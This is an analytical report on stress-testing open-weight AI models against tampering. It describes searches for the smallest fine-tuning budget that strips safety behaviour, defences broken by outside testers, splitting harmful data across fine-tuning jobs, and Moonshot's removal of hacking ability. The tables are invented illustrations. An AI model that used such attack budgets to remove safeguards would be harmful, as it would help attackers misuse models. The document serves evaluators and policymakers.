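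In finance, Galbusera and colleagues call forward stress testing the "worst case" approach and reverse stress testing the "threshold" approach. The threshold approach avoids having to agree beforehand on how severe the scenario should be, but someone still has to choose the threshold. This approach can also take more computing when several risk factors vary.

*A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) connects a scenario, its plausibility and the resulting loss, so that anyone who specifies one can calculate the other two. It measures plausibility by Mahalanobis distance. In one example, a fund manager worries that two investment strategies will lose 10% and 20% in a year. Each strategy has a standard deviation of 10%, and their correlation is 0.25, so the scenario's distance is 2.07.

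Suppose the manager has half of the fund in each strategy, so this scenario would cost the fund 15%. The most plausible way to lose that much is for both strategies to lose 15%, at a distance of only 1.90. A manager who tested only the original scenario would think a loss of this size required a more unusual year than it does. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only one tampering attack will probably overestimate the budget needed to break the model, because an attack with a smaller budget may do equal harm.

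### Searching for the likeliest failure

Aircraft engineers face a similar search problem. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to examine ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Such a system fails so rarely that engineers could run a huge number of random simulations and learn little about how it fails. In adaptive stress testing, a search program instead controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the movements of the aircraft, and uses the results of earlier attempts to find sequences of disturbances that lead to a near collision.

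The program earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for each improbable disturbance. The penalty comes from the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Logarithms add when probabilities multiply, so the total measures how improbable the whole sequence is:

log *P*(sequence) = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ

Suppose either three slow reactions by a pilot, each with a probability of 0.1, or one rare movement, with a probability of 0.0001, would cause a near collision. The three reactions together have a probability of 0.001, so the program ranks them above the rare movement even though they involve more disturbances.

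*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ships. A program steers several vessels at once and tries to make them collide with a ship that has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The program loses reward when the vessels change course abruptly, which keeps their behaviour realistic.

Sitorus and colleagues describe three possible goals for such tests: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For deliberate tampering, the second goal becomes finding the failure that takes the fewest resources to cause. Resource use can be summed, as log probabilities can, so a search program could lose reward for each training step or harmful example it uses.

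Estimating a probability makes more sense for accidental tampering than for deliberate attacks. An evaluator might report that one ordinary fine-tuning job in fifty breaks the model's refusals, but that figure would be nearly meaningless as an estimate of the risk from attacks.

### A search procedure for tampering

An evaluator could find a model's break point as follows:

1. **Define failure.** Choose the harm test, the grader, the score that counts as broken and the capability that the tampered model must keep. Do this before seeing any results.
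2. **Choose the budget axes.** These might be training steps, the share of harmful examples and the number of tuning attempts. Keep everything else fixed and report it.
3. **Search coarsely.** Start with a very small budget and multiply it by ten until the model breaks. Unlearned models have lost their protection after a single training step, so the search should start there.
4. **Narrow the bracket.** Test budgets between the largest that failed to break the model and the smallest that succeeded.
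5. **Repeat the search with other attacks and random seeds.** The worst attack at a small budget may not be the worst at a larger one, so it isn't safe to drop the losers early.
6. **Judge who could afford the cheapest break.** Include the cost of finding it as well as the cost of repeating it.

The coarse search takes less compute if the evaluator saves copies of the model during one long training run instead of doing a separate run for each number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues already collect this kind of data when they measure harmfulness at 21 points. But many training schedules reduce the learning rate towards the planned end of the run, so the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step run aren't the same as a run planned for 200 steps. The evaluator should confirm any apparent break with a run planned to end at that step.

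### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know how many training steps it takes to break each of two models, A and B. Each step uses 16 harmful examples. A model counts as broken if it scores at least 0.5 for harmfulness and keeps at least 90% of its original capability. Every run below meets the capability condition.

The evaluator first tries 10, 100 and 1,000 steps on Model A. Only the longest run breaks it, so the break point for this attack lies between 100 and 1,000 steps. The evaluator next tries 316 steps, the square root of 100 × 1,000, which divides the range into two equal ratios. The model breaks again, so the evaluator keeps narrowing the range the same way. The model holds at 178 steps, breaks at 237 and holds at 205. These seven runs place the break point between 205 and 237 steps. The evaluator then runs the same tests on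 Model B.

| Training steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 178 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 205 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 237 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 316 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Both models first reach 0.5 at 237 steps, Model A abruptly and Model B gradually. Increasing training by 16%, from 205 to 237 steps, raises Model A's score by 0.37 but Model B's by only 0.04.

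For Model B, the break point depends mostly on the threshold. If the evaluator had set it at 0.3, Model B would have broken between 10 and 100 steps. At 0.7, it would have broken between 316 and 1,000. Model A would still have broken between 205 and 237 steps at 0.3, and only slightly later, between 237 and 316, at 0.7. A single number is therefore a fair summary of Model A, but the evaluator should publish the whole curve for Model B.

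Measurement error also matters more for Model B. If the evaluator uses 200 harmful requests, each score has a standard error of up to about 0.035, so 0.47 and 0.51 are too close to tell apart. Running the test again could easily move the narrow bracket of 205 to 237.

A sudden drop in measured safety can also come from the scoring method. Suppose a harmful task has ten stages, and the grader gives credit only if the model gets all ten right. If training raises the model's accuracy at each stage from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. This scoring makes a moderate improvement in ability look like a sudden collapse in safety. The completion rate is still useful because an attacker may need the whole task done, but only the accuracy at each stage would have given early warning.

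The evaluator then repeats the attack on Model A with other random seeds. With 100 steps, one run in ten breaks the model, so an attacker would need ten attempts on average, or 1,000 steps. If the 237-step attack works six times in ten, it takes fewer steps on average, about 395 (237 / 0.6). Reporting 100 steps as the break point without counting the failed attempts would make the attack look easier than it is.

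Finally, the evaluator varies the share of harmful data and repeats the search for Model A.

| Share of harmful examples | Fewest steps that broke the model | Harmful examples used, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 237 | 3,792 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,440 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 1,920 |

When the attacker's budget is measured in two ways, the break point becomes a frontier. None of these attacks needs less than another on both measures, so the best choice depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who has the weights would use only harmful data and finish in 237 steps, which might cost a few dollars.

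Suppose a company sells fine-tuning, limits each job to 1,000 steps and reliably rejects data that is more than 5% harmful. The attack with 10% harmful data would fail the inspection and the one with 2% would exceed the step limit, so none of the three attacks would work as a single job. If the inspection missed the 10% data set, a customer could break the model's safety behaviour within the limit. Running six jobs in a row on the 2% data might also break it. The company can therefore see from the frontier which controls it is relying on, which it could not see from a single break point.

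An evaluator who converts every axis into dollars and reports one minimum cost should also publish the frontier, because prices differ between attackers, especially for data and skill.

### What a failed search proves

The true break point is the fewest steps that any possible attack needs to break a model's safety behaviour. An evaluator can try only some of the possible attacks, so each break they find gives an upper limit on that number. If one attack breaks a model in 237 steps, the true break point is at most 237. If every attack the evaluator tries fails to break the model within 10,000 steps, an untried attack could still break it in 10.

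Repeating an attack many times gives a better estimate of how often it works, but doesn't show whether an untried attack would work. If 20 runs with different seeds all fail, the attack could still have a 14% chance of working on each run, since 20 failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Running it 200 times would settle whether the chance is that high.

Sitorus and colleagues make a related distinction between searching for failures and proving that a system has none, but they say engineers deem a system safe if a limited search finds no failure. That may be reasonable for ordinary shipping, where people rarely try to cause collisions, but much less so for a model that faces deliberate attacks.

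Developers of tamper-resistant models have made this mistake. Casper and colleagues note that outside testers needed only hundreds of fine-tuning steps to break some defences that were said to withstand thousands. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the original tests could defeat them. They warn that evaluations can easily make such defences seem more durable than they are.

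The outside testers succeeded with fewer steps than the developers had used, so in these cases running the original attacks for longer would not have exposed the problem. Once a model has withstood a few thousand steps of one attack, an evaluator will usually learn more by changing the attack than by continuing it. Longer runs still matter, since Zloczower and colleagues found that extra training wore down most defences. But longer runs are easier to automate than new attacks, and developers are less likely to overlook them.

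A measured break point depends as much on the testers as on the model. Evaluators can't remove this problem, but they can help readers judge it by reporting how many kinds of attack they tried, how many hours they spent, and how the lowest break point changed as they worked. Suppose the first ten hours lower it from 5,000 steps to 300, and the next hundred hours lower it only to 237. Testers of similar skill probably won't soon find an attack that needs far fewer steps, though somebody with a new idea might. If the lowest break point was still falling quickly when the money ran out, the search stopped too early.

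It also helps if the searchers didn't build the defence. They have less reason to want it to succeed, and they are less likely to share the designers' assumptions about how an attack would work.

### A defence that lasted for 10,000 steps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that works before the model learns anything dangerous. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A list of suspicious terms picked out documents for closer inspection, and a trained classifier helped decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

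They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the filtered models. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Existing defences added after training withstood far less fine-tuning.

As argued above, a failed search like this one can't rule out a fine-tuning attack that needs fewer resources. But it is more convincing than a similar result for unlearning, because there is a good explanation for it. Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that remains in the weights, so a clever attacker may find a shortcut to it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to supply it, and cleverness can't replace data as easily. This explanation may be weaker for larger models, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

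O'Brien and colleagues also found that, without fine-tuning, the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. This attack needs no training steps for someone who already has the right documents, so a report that gave the model's break point only in training steps would leave it out. The evaluator needs another axis for the information the attacker can provide, and has to judge how much the model adds for someone who already has that information.

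Filtering is suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It offers little protection against a model writing threats or abuse, because an ordinary model already has almost all the knowledge needed.

### Whether to publish the break point

A published break point might help attackers judge which models are easy to alter and how much effort to expect. For an open-weight model, the number reveals little, because anyone with the weights can run a similar search with few resources. The exact data and settings are more sensitive, particularly if they took experts months to find.

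The developer could therefore publish the definition of failure, the types of attack, the budgets and the results, but give the settings only to trusted reviewers. In the nuclear tests, operators similarly had to give regulators and reviewers access to the evidence, while the public versions left out information that could endanger a plant's security.

Companies that sell fine-tuning have a stronger reason to keep these results secret. If such a company announced that 2% harmful data breaks its model's safety behaviour after 6,000 steps, customers would know how to split harmful training across several jobs. The company could instead give the full frontier to a regulator or an independent evaluator, fix the weakness and then publish the details. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only before release.

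## What the results can justify: release, safeguards and further tests

A bank that does badly in a stress test has to hold more capital. In the United States it usually does this by cutting dividends and share buybacks, as the legal scholar Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for a Microsoft project. According to American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing*, the Federal Reserve measures how far the bank's capital ratio falls during the scenario, then adds a buffer based on that fall to the bank's minimum requirement. If the ratio falls from 12% to 7%, the bank needs a buffer of about 5 points on top of the usual 4.5%, plus a little more if it plans to pay dividends.

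A developer whose model fails a tampering test can change the model, restrict who gets it, or release it anyway, but it can't fix the problem by adding to a financial reserve. The test is useful only if it helps the developer choose among those three options.

### Why AI developers have no equivalent of capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. They give three reasons:

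1. **Harms share no common unit.** A bank's losses are all in money, so one reserve can cover their sum. An agent may leak records, lose money and break a rule in a single session, and people have no agreed exchange rate between these harms.
2. **Safeguards aren't interchangeable.** A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source. A company with spare staff to review an agent's actions can't use them to reverse an action that has already happened.
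3. **Some harm is permanent.** Later income can make good a financial loss, but nobody can take back a leaked dataset.

The first reason is overstated. Courts and governments regularly put money values on injury and death, and people can use an exchange rate even if they dispute it. A bigger difference is who bears the loss. Bad loans automatically reduce a bank's capital, which gives its owners a reason to be careful. Harm from a tampered model falls mostly on strangers, and the developer pays only if the law requires it. Compulsory insurance could give developers some of that incentive and compensate some victims, but it wouldn't make the model harder to tamper with.

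The second reason is mostly right, although Nagaraj and Lee's own model contains an exception. Human review and limits on an agent's reach both reduce recoverable financial losses in the model, so a company can partly replace one with the other. Each safeguard also becomes less useful as the company adds more of it. In their simulation, the first units of review capacity cut the 99th-percentile loss by $4,056 each, and the last by $589.

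Nagaraj and Lee support the third reason with a theorem. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least θ dollars and happens in a fraction *p* of sessions, where *p* is below 1%. The average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is then at least

θ × *p* / 0.01

however much the company spends on reviewing actions or making them reversible. With their illustrative figures of $50,000 and about 0.59%, the average is nearly $30,000, because catastrophes make up about 59% of those worst sessions. The company's limit was $2,500. It could meet the limit only through prevention, which means making the catastrophic action impossible in the first place.

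The theorem depends heavily on the paper's stated assumption that only prevention affects irreversible harm. But in the paper's simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they looked at, including irreversible ones. Review alone still couldn't bring catastrophes below about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions, or 660 a year for a company with a million annual sessions. So review does reduce irreversible harm, but the remaining harm may be unacceptable.

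How well the assumption fits tampering depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can inspect requests and stop some harmful ones, but nobody reviews what an attacker does with a private copy. The theorem is therefore most convincing for open-weight models, even though Nagaraj and Lee were writing about agents that a company operates itself.

### Filtering, staged release and withholding the weights

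Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the closest a developer can come to prevention, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that it can work for specialised knowledge. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers the need for it in a final test must either retrain the model or filter the data for the next one.

Staged release gives the developer time to react. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to run many fine-tuning attacks, since one tester stripped the refusals from Kimi K2.5 in about ten hours. It is also long enough to add some refusal training,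 which the same attacks would probably remove, but far too short to filter the data and retrain a large model. A short delay therefore helps mainly if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

A developer can also keep the weights permanently private and sell access to the model. This restricts access to the model's abilities only until someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* puts the usual delay at 6 to 18 months and calls it a blessing. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already so useful to hackers that nobody can restrict these abilities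 to well-meaning people.

Both can be right, because the delay applies to the newest abilities and the open models already have the older ones. How much a few months help depends on the harm. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time. Protection against biological weapons takes much longer to build, so the same delay achieves less.

### What would stand behind a failed test

American regulators ran their first big stress test in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough money from investors. Judge considers this funding critical to the test's rigour and credibility. Regulators hesitate to run a public test that may expose weak banks unless they can contain the consequences. Without the funding, they would have had a strong reason to choose a milder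 scenario.

AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models. If the only possible response to a failure is to abandon an expensive model, everyone involved has a reason to prefer a weak attack. Agreeing on a fallback in advance would reduce that pressure. For most large developers, the obvious fallback is to sell access without publishing the weights, which preserves much of the income. A university or small company may not have the servers to do this. A government could encourage such developers to test honestly by offering to host a failed model or help pay for retraining.

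A published model can't be made safe again at any price, whereas public money could make a bank sound after it failed the 2009 stress test. The fallback for a model therefore has to be ready before release.

In June 2026, according to Quartz, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. This would stop developers from ignoring a failed test. But failing would also have worse consequences for them, which would give them more reason to want an easy test, so someone else would have to choose the attack. Quartz describes which models and risks the rules would cover, but doesn't mention an attack budget or pass mark.

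### Whether to publish the test in advance

For more than a decade the Federal Reserve designed its stress test scenarios alone and explained little about how it chose them. In 2025 it proposed to open them to public comment. It left banks' existing capital buffers in place for the 2026 round, and its board adopted the final reforms in September 2026.

American Action Forum sets out the arguments on both sides. Outside experts may notice dangers supervisors have missed, and banks can plan better if they understand why the test predicts large losses. Public debate can also make the scenarios more legitimate. But a bank that knows the scenario can rearrange its investments to do well in it without becoming safer, and banks will lobby against assumptions that hurt their own business. Even without advance notice, a single official scenario encourages all banks to prepare for the same crisis,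 and may push risk into parts of the financial system that regulators watch less closely.

Disclosure can also slow changes to a test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen link the outdated model in the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the regulator's legal duty to keep the two companies fully informed of any changes.

Preparing for a known test is a bigger problem in tampering tests than in bank stress tests. Extra capital helps a bank in any crisis, but a defence tuned against one known attack may fail against a different one, as Booster did against TamperBench's full attack.

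A reasonable compromise is to publish the choices that outsiders might dispute, such as the attack budget and what counts as failure, and keep part of the test secret. The evaluator could keep at least one attack private until after the decision, then publish a description and replace it. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, AISI showed that outsiders can run a private attack without revealing the method even to their co-authors.

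Keeping the attack secret also has drawbacks, because a developer whose model fails may not know what to fix and may reasonably suspect that the evaluator made a mistake. An independent reviewer could check the disputed result. The developer could also see the details after the decision, as long as the next test uses a different attack.

### A separate pass mark for each kind of scenario

A tampering test doesn't have to lead to a single verdict. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* compares eight fields and distinguishes strict tests before approval, as in aviation and medicine, from tests that mainly provide information about risk, as in cybersecurity and banking. American bank tests do both, since their results also set capital requirements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness for AI models, chosen according to demonstrated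 safety and the risks of the particular case.

The table sets out one way to combine these ideas. It is a proposal, and no regulator uses it.

| Scenario | What the model must achieve | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Customers fine-tune the model for harmless purposes | Safety behaviour survives in nearly every run | The developer repairs the safeguards before release |
| A well-funded attacker removes the safeguards | The tampered model adds little harm to what people can already do | The developer keeps the weights private |
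| Proxy test, such as a latent-space perturbation | No pass mark | Researchers look for the cause and for prompts with the same effect |

The strictest requirement applies to the mildest scenario, in which customers fine-tune a model on their own documents, because these customers do not want to remove its safeguards and may not notice if they do. If 200 runs with a random sample of customers' data and settings produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%, since a rate of 1.5% would produce no failures in 200 runs only about 5% of the time. Current models might not pass, but the requirement is realistic enough to be worth setting.

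In the second scenario, the evaluator should assume the attacker succeeds and measure what the tampered model lets people do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Developers should not base a release decision on proxy tests, because the evidence that these tests predict future prompts is still too weak. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a perturbation is a direct test and belongs in the second row.

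### Objections

The rule in the second row has the problem Wallace and colleagues warned about, in which many small increases in ability add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the rule lets each new model score up to 3 points more than the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best model could score 30 points more without any developer breaking the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about developers who measure their risks against those of competitors. The rule needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date, and an absolute limit that applies whatever rivals have published.

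The second row also leaves out the benefits of release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It also argues that open models may reduce the much larger danger of AI takeover by speeding up safety research and raising public awareness of AI. Someone could consistently accept both claims and want to release a model that fails the test, but the benefits are even harder to measure than the harm, and the developer is poorly placed to judge them impartially. It would be better to report the harm first and let a separate decision-maker weigh it against the benefits.

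Another difficulty is that the proposal has no row for an ordinary criminal with a few hundred dollars. A funded attacker can do everything that criminal can, but may do less total damage than thousands of people with a downloaded copy. The evaluator can account for this by counting the harm from everyone who would use the tampered model once somebody posted it, which makes the estimate more realistic but less certain.

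Finally, pass marks for tampering tests may stay in force after the reasons for them no longer hold. Experts in the Microsoft project agreed that early choices in the design of a testing system are difficult to scale down or undo later. The first pass marks would rest on very little evidence, so a regulator should give them an expiry date.

### What developers' safety frameworks commit to

Many large AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and how they will respond. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

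Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Bank supervisors also use "severe" loosely in their principles, but they then provide a scenario that specifies an unemployment rate.

The assessment concerns the frameworks in general and doesn't score tampering separately. Its categories cover tampering under security measures, which protect the weights from theft, and under deployment measures, which include safety fine-tuning that an attacker with the weights can undo. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further. It called for testing dangerous abilities in models without safety training, because attackers might steal the weights. Like the second row of the table, this approach treats the safeguards as already gone.

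Few frameworks say what a developer will do if a test goes badly. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to withstand a $500 fine-tuning attack than a promise to use appropriate safeguards. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would reduce the advantage of being vague.

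### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights in November. It made the model by training Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, for much longer. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts that the company found hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on both.

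The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
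| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the version with the material had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal eliminated only about a sixth of that gain. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model better at hacking than any that already existed. The company didn't claim to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This relative standard can loosen with each release, although it is more specific than most frameworks.

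AISI later tested the released model on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026 that AISI takes to represent the best closed models of that month. The released model therefore seems to have little room to improve before it breaks Moonshot's rule.

That makes it important to know whether an attacker could restore what Moonshot removed. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and AISI examined the model as released. On Moonshot's benchmark, regaining half of the missing 9.5 points would be enough to match DeepSeek's model.

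The evidence from other models is mixed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long fine-tuning, but the researchers had trained them from scratch without the dangerous material. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking probably remains in the weights, which should make that ability easier to restore. But OpenAI's testers barely improved gpt-oss at hacking when they trained it on practice challenges, so an attacker might need better data or more skill than the testers had.

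An outside evaluator could fine-tune the published weights on public security material at several budgets and see how far the score rises from 81.0% towards 90.5%. Moonshot could run a more demanding test by fine-tuning on the material it removed. It also has a version trained with that material, which shows roughly what a successful attacker would end up with, though specialised training might take the model further. Moonshot could check whether that version, too, stays behind the closed models in its rule. If it does, the release doesn't depend on the filtering. Otherwise, Moonshot is relying on a defence that nobody has publicly tested against tampering.
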